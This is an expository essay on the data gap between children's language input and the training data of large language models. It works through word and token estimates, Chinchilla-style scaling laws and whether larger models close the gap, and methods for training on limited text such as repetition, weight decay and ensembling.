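# The data gap between children and large language models: what it means for scaling forecasts and for cognitive modelling

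## How large is the gap, and what does it count?

The data gap is the difference between how much language a child receives and how much is used to train a large language model. Children become fluent after hearing roughly tens of millions of words, and the total reaches a few hundred million by adulthood if it includes reading. Developers train large language models on trillions of words. Psychologists and AI researchers usually give the gap as a power of ten, and their estimates range from a thousandfold (10³) to a millionfold (10⁶). Much of that variation comes from decisions about what to count.

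### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and English text has about 1.3 tokens per word. After "the cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" and "floor" high probabilities and "of" a very low one. To produce text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

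The model calculates the probabilities using its parameters, which are billions of numbers that start at random values and change during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the computer works through a huge body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Loss measures how far off the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Researchers report the average over many tokens, in units called nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about e⁻², or 14 per cent. Lower loss is better, but no model reaches zero because people's next words are not fully predictable.

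A finished model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, the text that a user supplies. Give it three invented verbs with their past tenses and then a fourth verb alone, and it will usually continue the pattern. This is in-context learning. The parameters stay as they were, and once the prompt is gone so is whatever the model picked up from it. Anyone who counts only the examples in the prompt will find the model as quick as a child. But the ability itself rests on pretraining, and Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, noted that it seems to emerge only at very large scales of training data. (A child who learns a card game in ten minutes is drawing on years of earlier experience too, so the same question of where to start counting comes up on the human side.)

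Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Write D(p) for the amount of data that takes a learner to level p. The sample efficiency of a child relative to a model is then

D_model(p) / D_child(p),

with the same p above and below the line. Most published figures for the gap divide total input by total input and leave p out. The totals are still the place to begin, because they are what people have measured.

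### How much language a child receives

Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, put a soft upper bound of about one million words a month on the language that people around a child produce. That makes 60 million words by the age of five and roughly 200 million by twenty. He estimated that reading two or three 100,000-word books a week adds more than 10 million words a year, which over ten to fifteen years brings a literate 20-year-old's total to as many as 400 million. For children in homes with little talk, he used about 100,000 words a month, which gives 6 million words by five and, with generous rounding, 30 million by twenty, not counting reading.

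The upper figure is based on Roy and colleagues' *Predicting the birth of a spoken word* (2015), which drew on recordings of a single child's home, and Emmanuel Dupoux's *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which converted results from several older studies into hours and words of speech. The lower figure comes from Bergelson and colleagues (2019), who pooled recordings of North American babies from several collections. Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) kept the same monthly range and gave 30 to 40 million words as an approximate upper bound by age three.

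Nobody has transcribed a whole childhood, so all of these counts are extrapolated from samples. The usual method is to put a small recorder on the child and let software estimate how many words the adults nearby say. This is difficult because spoken words run together without clear acoustic boundaries. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) compares two such programs, LENA and ALICE, on four English-language collections. ALICE's average error was 17 percentage points lower than LENA's. When two tools differ by that much, no single count can be treated as very precise, though the uncertainty is small compared with the tenfold range between homes.

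Full transcripts are even scarcer. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) put the English part of CHILDES, the main public archive of children's conversations, at only about 29 million words across all its children, which is less than Frank's upper bound for one three-year-old. Their own head-camera recordings, BabyView, yielded about 2.8 million tokens from 20 English-speaking families, with individual families contributing from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens.

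Multiplying words per hour by hours of attention gives a more transparent estimate of a lifetime total. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018), a mathematical study of vocabulary learning, uses published rates of 600 to 3,000 words an hour to calculate two totals over 18 years. The total is 142 million words at 1,800 words an hour for 12 hours a day, and 31.6 million at 600 words an hour for 8 hours a day. Frank's million words a month amounts to about 2,800 words an hour over a 12-hour day, which is near the top of the published range, as expected for an upper bound.

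### How much text goes into a model

Frank compared his bounds for humans with two models that are now outdated. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had a training set of about 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) had about one trillion. He estimated a gap of at least three orders of magnitude for the most literate adults and up to five for children. He also mentioned a leaked figure of 3.6 trillion tokens for one company's model.

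Reports on more recent models give a range of figures. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 32 trillion for the smaller of its two models and 33 trillion for the larger. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 8.2 trillion, which is at the low end for current models. All of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters.

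The leading closed models are a blank. Their developers do not publish token counts, so any figure for them is a guess. Even among open-weight models disclosure is patchy. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, audited a random sample of 40 technical reports and found the number of pretraining tokens in 29 of them. Only two described the mixture of training data well enough for someone else to rebuild it. (Language models did the coding for the audit and agreed poorly on that second item, so the two is a soft number.)

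Now take one ratio in full, with 15 trillion tokens for the model and 100 million words for the child. The first step is to put both in the same unit:

15 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 tokens per word ≈ 11.5 trillion words

11.5 trillion words ÷ 100 million words ≈ 115,000

So the model gets about 115,000 times as much language as the child, a gap of five orders of magnitude. The ratio is about 250,000 for DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens and about 63,000 for A.X K2's 8.2 trillion. Many comparisons don't convert tokens to words, which inflates the ratio by 30 per cent, a trivial error at this scale.

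The factor of 1.3 is less reliable than it looks. It holds for English prose under common tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), but training corpora also contain computer code, mathematics and other languages. The count also depends on the tokenizer. The one for the model Motif 3 can turn a frequent sequence of words into a single token, and *Motif 3* (2026) gives the same training set as 12.5 trillion tokens by that tokenizer but more than 15 trillion by any of the others it was compared with. Code is a larger problem than tokenizer differences, because if only half of a 15-trillion-token corpus were ordinary prose, the ratio of prose to a child's words would drop below 60,000. Few developers describe their mixture in detail, so outsiders mostly cannot work out the real share.

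### What moves the figure

Hold the model fixed at 11.5 trillion words, and the choice of child alone moves the ratio by a factor of more than sixty.

| Learner and what is counted | Words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, Frank's lower bound | 6 million | 1,900,000 |
| 18 years at 600 words an hour, 8 hours a day | 31.6 million | 365,000 |
| Five-year-old, Frank's upper bound | 60 million | 190,000 |
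| 18 years at 1,800 words an hour, 12 hours a day | 142 million | 81,000 |
| 20-year-old, Frank's upper bound, speech only | 200 million | 58,000 |
| 20-year-old, Frank's upper bound, with reading | 400 million | 29,000 |

The size of the gap depends a good deal on the age at which the human's words are counted. A 20-year-old has heard several times as much language as a five-year-old, yet the five-year-old already speaks fluently. The five-year-old's count is therefore the fair one for studying fluent conversation, while the adult's count, with reading included, is the fair one for studying how people pass a university examination.

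The size of the gap also depends on whether the count includes overheard speech. Dupoux took child-directed speech, the speech that adults address to children, to be 62 to 64 per cent of all the speech an infant hears. Counting all speech therefore gives a total about 1.6 times as large as counting child-directed speech alone. If the 100 million words in the worked example include overheard speech, leaving it out cuts them to about 63 million and raises the ratio from 115,000 to about 183,000. These counts don't measure how much children learn from overheard speech.

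Counting repeated text only once lowers the ratio. A token count measures all the text processed, and developers may run some of the same text through the model more than once. A run of 15 trillion tokens could consist of four passes, or epochs, over 3.75 trillion unique tokens. Counted by unique tokens, the ratio to the child would fall to about 29,000. For small models, a count of unique tokens can understate the model's exposure relative to a child's. In his 2026 experiments, Frank trained models on 24 million words of transcribed speech to children, roughly the total input of a three-year-old, and made multiple passes over it. Such a model gets no more distinct text than the child but many more exposures to each sentence. People also go over remembered conversations in their heads, and no count includes that repetition.

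The pretraining count of 15 trillion tokens also leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, where the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model generates hundreds to thousands of attempts.

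The same essay gives the largest of the commonly cited ratios, close to a million. It assumes a child gets 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, and compares this with "10s to 100s of trillions" of tokens for frontier models. Dividing 10 trillion by 200 million gives 50,000. A ratio of a million would require a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, far more than any published count. The upper half of the range is conjecture about closed models, so 115,000 is a better figure to use, though it could be off by a factor of several in either direction.

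### Counting what a child sees

Children also see, hear and touch things while people talk to them. Some researchers think a fair count should include all of this, but estimates that try to include it differ even on whether children or language models receive more data.

In 2024, the computer scientist Yann LeCun made the best-known estimate of a child's visual data. He assumed that two million optic-nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second and multiplied by the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in the first four years, which gives about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A text corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes a token, comes to 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this estimate, a four-year-old has taken in, through the eyes alone, more than 50 times as much data as a language model trained on that corpus.

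LeCun's figure of 10 bytes a second per fibre looks far too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured signals in guinea-pig retinas and estimated from them that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through about a million fibres. That is 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's rate. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second eye adds much less information than the first. If it adds a fifth as much, the child receives about 86 terabytes in the first four years, and the lead over the same text corpus shrinks from 57-fold to about fourfold. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens take up 66 terabytes, which reduces the lead to about 1.3-fold.

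*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives a far smaller estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for everything the senses deliver from birth to adulthood. The paper does not derive this figure, which is well below the size of a modern text corpus. Eighteen years contain a little under 400 million waking seconds, so 100 billion tokens would be about 260 a second, roughly what one would get by summarising a single picture each second in a few hundred tokens. The retinal signal, cut into two-byte units, would come to 750,000 units a second.

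The estimates differ by a factor of thousands mainly because they measure different things. LeCun's figure is the capacity of the optic nerve. The retinal measurements give the information that passes along it, much of which repeats from one moment to the next, since a room looks nearly the same a second later. Counting in tokens assumes that irrelevant detail has already been discarded, and nobody knows how much of what a child sees is irrelevant to learning words. There is no agreed way to convert seconds of sight into words of text. Many current models also train on images, so a count that includes what the child sees ought to include those images too. The language count has faults, but it at least measures both children and models in words. It is also unclear whether rich sensory input explains children's efficiency, since people born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else.

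### The same performance at what?

Every ratio so far leaves out the p in D(p). Frank himself raised this problem, noting that some of the apparent difference between children and models may come from how researchers test them. Researchers give models complex reasoning tests written for adults, but give children simple tasks with a great deal of support. An experimenter might act out a scene with toys, check that the child is following, and accept pointing as an answer. If a model fails an examination and a four-year-old passes a puppet task, we can't tell from those results which of them is ahead.

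Matching the tests is hard because most experiments with young children use objects or pictures and cannot be given unchanged to a text-only model. Frank named two attempts at comparable tests, a set of word-learning tasks called MEWL and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which covers social understanding. To control for vocabulary, Feng and colleagues kept a test item only if every token in it occurred in the BabyView transcripts, so that no model lost marks for words missing from the children's recordings. One of their tests uses minimal pairs, two sentences of which only one is grammatical. A model is correct when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, which is a different task from speaking or understanding.

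Even knowing a word is measured differently in children and models. In Frank's 2026 comparison, a child knows a word when a parent reports that the child says it. For models, Frank tracked how the probability the model assigned to the word in running text changed over training. A toddler may understand a word for months before saying it, while a model can predict a word well in familiar phrases without knowing it in any sense a parent would accept. The two measures can still show how learning speeds up or slows down in each learner, but they do not identify a point at which a child and a model know a word equally well.

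Frank answered his own objection by arguing that adults pass most of the tests that people set for language models, and do so on a few hundred million words at most. Better-matched tests would then shrink the gap without closing it. This seems right, but it compares adults with fully trained models, and the two know different things. A large model holds facts, languages and programming libraries that no single adult has come across, and some of its trillions of training tokens went to learning those. Its developers also chose the size of the training run to get the best product they could afford, not to find the smallest amount of text that yields a competent speaker.

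The figure of 115,000 is thus a ratio of inputs. It would also be the ratio of sample efficiencies only if a model needed all 15 trillion tokens to match the child's abilities, and how many it needs depends heavily on the skill. A model may need only a tiny fraction of them to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. Competitions such as BabyLM test this directly by capping the training text at 10 or 100 million words. The fraction is probably much larger for learning the rules of a new board game at school, which is Frank's example of what a child with little language input can still do.

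## Could a larger model close the gap?

A larger language model needs less text to reach a given loss. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that the largest current models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is roughly equivalent to one parameter, the brain is twenty times the size of those models, and perhaps that is why a child can learn from so few words. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that give loss as a function of model size and data, can be used to check this explanation. According to these formulas, if a model already has a sensible balance of size and text, making it larger reduces the text it needs by a factor of about ten, while the gap is a factor of about 100,000.

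### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law takes its name from DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The rest are constants, with published values of E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

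E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. A/N^α, the size term, is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters. B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Both terms shrink slowly as N and D grow. Doubling the text cuts the data term by only 18 per cent, and halving that term takes about twelve times as much text. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.08, the data term is 0.16 and the total loss is about 1.94.

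Parameters and text compete for the same budget, since training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and cuts the text by 1 per cent. The cost stays the same, the size term falls by about α per cent of itself, and the data term rises by about β per cent of itself. The swap is worth making as long as the fall exceeds the rise, so the lowest loss for the money comes where they balance:

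αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This is the compute-optimal condition. (Setting the derivative of L to zero with ND held constant gives the same equation.) In practice, the condition gives about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this guidance held up under changes to the analysis.

### What an infinitely large model would save

Start with a compute-optimal model and ask how little text a much larger one would need for the same loss. By the condition above, the size term is β/α times the data term, so the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term can rise by the same amount before the loss gets any worse. If D∞ is the smaller amount of text that the infinite model needs, then

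B/D∞^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D∞ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published constants, the saving is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or a factor of about 8.5. E, A, B and the size of the original run all cancel, so the saving is the same for small and large runs. Patel describes this calculation in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and rounds the answer to ten. Dividing the ratio of 115,000 by 8.5 leaves a ratio of about 13,500.

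The saving depends on which model the infinitely large one has to match. If r is the ratio of that model's size term to its data term, the same steps give a saving of (1 + r)^(1/β). A compute-optimal model has r = β/α, or 0.82. A 10,000-fold saving would require an r of about 12, meaning that having too few parameters would have to add about twelve times as much to the model's loss as having too little text.

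In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants using 240 of the original runs, which they recovered from a published graph. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent on a typical dataset. Their fit is E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla's designers used, whereas the old constants implied about 70. With the new constants, the saving falls slightly, to 7.1.

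A more basic worry is the plus sign between the size and data terms. Patel's argument begins from the fact that they add independently, so that an extra parameter is worth the same however much text the model gets. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is false. In their measurements, increasing size and text together lowered loss by more than the separate effects would add up to. They proposed a coupled law,

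L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. On their two main sets of runs, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. The algebra of the saving survives the change, because holding the loss constant still means holding the sum inside the brackets constant. Only the values of α and β differ.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the original formula to small models trained on far less text than in the other fits. Some were trained on as few as 30 million tokens, which is less than many five-year-olds have heard.

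| Fit | α | β | Saving from infinite size | r needed for a 10,000-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 | 12 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 | 28 |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 | 54 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs, additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 | 8 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs, coupled | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 | 35 |
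| Videau and colleagues, Meta's runs, additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 | 16 |
| Videau and colleagues, Meta's runs, coupled | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 330 |

(Farseer is an earlier project's collection of 404 training runs. The savings and the values of r follow from the fitted exponents by the formulas above.)

The savings range from 2.7 to 14. The coupled law predicts the held-out runs better and gives the lower figure on both sets. Patel was right that different constants would not change the nature of the result. His conclusion does not depend on his premise about independent terms, which is wrong.

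### Small models trained on a great deal of text

Patel's factor of ten applies to compute-optimal models, but many models in use are not compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model has a large r, and most of its avoidable loss comes from having too few parameters rather than too little training text.

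For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter, the original constants give a size term of 0.175 and a data term of 0.084. Their ratio r is 2.1, so an infinitely large model could match the 8-billion-parameter model with 55 times less text. With the corrected constants, r is 5.5 and the infinite model could use about 165 times less. Depending on the constants, it would need roughly 90 to 270 billion tokens, still 700 to 2,100 times the 100 million words of the child in the earlier comparison.

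So size can explain about two of the five powers of ten when the comparison is with a small, heavily trained model, which is a good deal more than Patel allows. But the infinite model then only matches one with 8 billion parameters, and people who find the data gap striking usually have much stronger models in mind. A 10,000-fold reduction in data would require an r of 12. With 15 trillion tokens, r is that high only if the model to be matched has about 45 million parameters, around the size of the smallest that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

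### The brain as a very large model

The formula also gives the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on a fixed amount of text. With the original constants:

100 million tokens: L = 1.69 + 410.7/(10⁸)^0.28 ≈ 4.05

15 trillion tokens: L = 1.69 + 410.7/(1.5 × 10¹³)^0.28 ≈ 1.8

A model with a loss of 4.05 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 57, compared with about 1 in 6 at a loss of 1.8. By the same formula, a model with only 39 million parameters could reach 4.05 after training on 855 million tokens. An arbitrarily large model trained on roughly a child's supply of language would therefore predict text about as well as this small model does after training on eight or nine times as much.

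Patel concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". Increasing model size narrows the data gap by a factor of ten, so something else about how people learn must explain the rest.

One reply is that AI companies and children face different limits. An AI company is short of computation, so it balances parameters (N) against text (D). A child is short of experience, because childhood lasts only so long, whereas more synapses require only more energy. Evolution therefore produced a brain with a huge N and a tiny D, along with inborn structure and ways of learning that suit that combination. This design makes sense when experience is limited, although it would be a terrible use of a fixed amount of computation. On this view, it is unsurprising that the brain seems to need so little data compared with models built for the opposite situation.

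The formula can be applied to the reply's point about size by treating each of 100 trillion synapses as a parameter and training the network on 100 million words, or 130 million tokens. With the corrected constants, the size term is below 0.01, so even an infinitely large network would have almost the same loss, about 4.1. Training would take around 8 × 10²² operations. With the same amount of compute, a compute-optimal model would have about 25 billion parameters, train on about 500 billion tokens and reach a loss of about 2.0.

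Growing today's models to the size of the brain would not close much of the gap either. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.01 nats. The larger model could match the smaller one with 1.6 times less text under the original constants, or 2.4 times less under the corrected ones.

The inborn structure and the ways of learning may well matter a great deal, but they would work by changing the constants, especially B and β, which would put the learner on a different curve. With B left at 410.7, β would have to rise from 0.28 to 0.46 for an infinitely large model to reach the same loss with 100 million tokens as it would now reach with 15 trillion. So a reply to Patel that relies on more than size accepts his point about a different curve. The remaining disagreement is over how hard that curve is to reach. Engineers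 might reach it with known methods, by using more computation on each sentence, or they might need a way of learning that nobody has yet found.

It is also unclear whether the brain makes up for having less data by using more computation. *llm catapult*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, says it is increasingly plausible that people learn with both less data and less total computation than neural networks, and that none of the explanations proposed so far is satisfactory.

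### How far the formula can be trusted

These calculations apply the formula far outside the range of the runs used to fit it. The smallest training sets in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit held nearly 40 times as many tokens as a child's 100 million words, and the brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest models had parameters. A child gets about one token for every million synapses. The closest runs in the original data are five with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Their losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of models trained with similar amounts of computation. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain why, and left these runs out of their main fit because the formula describes them badly.

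That is weak evidence, but it suggests that oversized models do worse than the formula predicts, which weakens the case for a larger model. The interaction that Videau and colleagues measured is consistent with this, since extra parameters help less when text is scarce.

Another weakness of the estimate suggests that models could do better than it predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on each piece of text at most once, so D measures both the amount of text available and the amount of training done on it. They attribute the data term partly to the finite number of optimisation steps, one for each batch of text. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, a batch held 512 passages of 4,096 tokens, so a single pass over 100 million tokens allowed fewer than 50 steps. With their constants, the predicted loss for an infinitely large model trained on that much text is about 6.8. Losses on different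 corpora aren't strictly comparable, but 6.8 is so far above 4.05 that neither figure deserves much weight.

Anyone with only 100 million tokens would train on them more than once. Qin and colleagues found that further passes over the same text brought the loss below what the single-pass formula gives, so 4.05 is not the lowest loss a model can reach with a child's quantity of language. Likewise, the factor of 8.5 is a limit only on what increasing the model's size can do with the rest of the training recipe unchanged.

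Equating synapses with parameters is also a guess. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, which suggests that counting synapses understates the brain. But much of that detail may serve no useful purpose, and a large share of the brain is devoted to seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. One participant in the online discussion *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* finds it bizarre to apply the formula to people at all, since it describes one current way of building and training language models. At 20 tokens per synapse, a brain would need 2,000 trillion tokens, far more than a human life could supply. This is a fair objection to any claim about the right size for a brain, but it weakens Patel's calculation less, because a model with infinitely many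 parameters is larger than the brain however many parameters a synapse is worth.

Models with equal loss can differ in ability, although loss is a good guide among models of one kind. Qin and colleagues plotted benchmark results against loss for models of up to 600 million parameters and found that they fell on a single curve, however the models had been given extra training. Even along such a curve, a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was four times the size of Chinchilla but was trained on far less text. The corrected constants put their losses less than 0.03 nats apart, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad set of examination questions. A 0.01-nat reduction in loss from a brain-sized model might therefore improve ability more than its size suggests.

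Loss is almost useless for comparing the abilities of language models and people. By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token but much worse at many other things. A child who understands a story may predict its next word badly, and the Chinchilla formula predicts only loss, not understanding.

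## How much more can be learned from a fixed stock of text?

Computation is growing much faster than the supply of text, which gives AI developers a practical reason to want models that learn more from less text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put annual growth at about fourfold for pretraining computation and 3 per cent for web text. A developer who follows the Chinchilla rule splits extra computation about equally between parameters and text, so if computation quadruples each year, the number of tokens needed roughly doubles.

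The best-known forecast comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, mostly at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training sets would be as large as the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers keep training small models on more text than the compute-optimal amount. The range spans only six years, even though public writing is hard to count, because demand is growing so fast that errors in the count have little effect on the date. If demand doubles each year, a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by only about three and a half years.

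A developer who runs out of new text can still use more computation to learn from the old text. Experiments on how much this helps are also relevant to the data gap, since part of the gap might exist only because text was plentiful and nobody had tried hard to use less of it.

### Repeating the text

The simplest method is to go through the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four epochs were nearly as good as new text. Beyond that the benefit fell off quickly, as Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) recall in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. So four passes over 100 million tokens do almost as much for a model as one pass over 400 million. Muennighoff and colleagues expressed this as a number of effective tokens:

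effective tokens = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant fitted to the experiments. When R is small, each extra pass counts almost in full. The total never exceeds U × (1 + R\*), however large R becomes.

Models can get worse with repetition, but the formula cannot describe this because its effective total can level off but never fall. When Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, its loss on new text fell over the first passes and then rose. The model was overfitting, which means it memorised sentences in its training text and became worse at predicting others.

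Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, dealt with this by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

In this law, a repeated token reduces the data term as much as a new one would, but every extra pass adds a penalty, which is larger when the model has more parameters per unique token. The coefficient P measures how readily a training recipe overfits. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the law to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. In a version with more constants, each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

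At some point, therefore, a developer with plenty of computation gains more from a bigger model than from another epoch. With 250 million unique tokens and 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, the original Chinchilla formula predicts the lowest loss for a 280-million-parameter model trained for 12 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained that model and reached a perplexity of 25.3. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.) Their own law predicted that 700 million parameters and 5 epochs would be best, and that combination gave a lower perplexity of 22.9.

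Qin and colleagues kept the idea of effective tokens but let the ceiling R\* vary with the model and the text. Their fit for repetition is

R\* = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

The two powers of N nearly cancel, so the ceiling depends almost entirely on how much text there is. For 100 million words, or 130 million tokens, and a model of 600 million parameters, R\* is about 27, so repetition could make the text worth up to 28 times that amount of new text. At 15 trillion tokens, which is far outside the experiments, R\* is about 0.2, and extra passes would add at most a fifth to the value of the first. By the same extrapolation, the old advice of four epochs suits only models of around 3 billion parameters with a compute-optimal amount of text.

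Repetition therefore helps most when text is as scarce as it is for a child. But the factor of 28 overstates the benefit, because the baseline is a single pass with large batches, which allows very few updates. A developer could make more updates in a single pass by using smaller batches.

### Stronger regularisation

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go on a fixed body of text with unlimited computation. They began with the standard recipe, tuning the model size and the number of epochs on 200 million tokens of web text, and reached a best loss of 3.75. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because both extra parameters and extra epochs led to overfitting.

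Their first remedy was more weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. A parameter keeps a large value only if the text keeps pushing it there, so a pattern that runs through the whole corpus survives better than the wording of one sentence. The best setting for large models turned out to be about 30 times the usual one. Once Kim and colleagues had retuned the recipe, bigger models were always better, and the loss followed

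L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. They took 3.43, the value for an infinitely large model, as the best the recipe can do. That is an extrapolation from four model sizes, though the estimate moved by no more than 0.02 when they repeated the experiment with different random seeds.

The penalty law of Lovelace and colleagues explains why this works. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 per cent. For a given model and text, setting the law's derivative with respect to R to zero gives a best total number of passes proportional to P^(−1/(1+β)). If nothing else changed, a 70 per cent reduction would allow about two and a half times as many passes before further repetition did harm. But strong weight decay also gave a higher loss in single-pass training at every budget, and with 250 million unique tokens it gave a lower loss than the usual setting only above roughly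 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. It would be a poor choice for a developer with text to spare, which may be why it wasn't standard practice.

Hiding part of the text also discourages memorisation. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model predicts each next token twice, once from the intact passage and once from a copy with a random share of the tokens blanked out. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. When added to strong weight decay, the method had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much unique text. It lowered the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, from 3.347 to 3.317. The same model gained 10 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but the comparison model had scored only 45 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

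Xu and colleagues also showed how easily a weak baseline can produce an apparent gain in sample efficiency. Earlier researchers had reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in blanks anywhere in a passage, beat ordinary models when text is scarce. With the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues found the same thing, with losses of 3.60 and 3.88. With strong weight decay the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary one 3.42. (The figure for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, so the two are best read as a tie.)

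### Ensembles, and what the gains are worth in text

Kim and colleagues' other remedy was to train several models on the same 200 million tokens, each with different random starting values and a different order of text, and to average their predictions. As more 300-million-parameter models are added to the ensemble, its loss falls towards a limit of 3.27, which is lower than the 3.43 of a single infinitely large model. One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, is that a text often contains several clues to the same answer. A single model tends to use only one of them, and models trained separately use different ones. Consistent with this, the best ensemble members were trained with less weight decay and for more epochs than the best single models, so each was somewhat overfitted in its own way.

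The estimated loss was 3.17 as both the number of ensemble members and their size went to infinity. Kim and colleagues measured the gain in sample efficiency by how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. It would need 2.29 times as much to match strong weight decay alone, and 5.17 times as much to match strong weight decay with ensembling. For models they actually trained, the multiple was 2.09 for a single model of 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 for an ensemble of five.

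A multiplier of five at 200 million tokens would matter more to developers if it held at trillions. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted the best loss of each recipe with

L = E + A/U^α

The exponents α all lay between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors E between 1.89 and 1.96. Suppose that both are exactly equal for two recipes and only A differs. If the standard recipe needs U′ tokens to match what the better one does with U, then

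A₁/U′^α = A₂/U^α

U′/U = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α)

The right-hand side doesn't contain U, so the multiplier is the same at every data size. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) A modest improvement in loss can greatly reduce the amount of text needed. With a floor of 1.9, the standard recipe's loss at 200 million tokens is 1.85 nats above the floor, and the best recipe's is 1.27 nats above it. The ratio of these gaps is only 1.46, but raising it to the power 1/0.235 gives a multiplier of about 5.

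The argument is less reliable at the scale of current models. By these fits, the two recipes would differ by only about 0.04 nats at 15 trillion tokens, which is less than the 0.07 spread between the fitted floors. A small error in a floor could double the multiplier or eliminate it.

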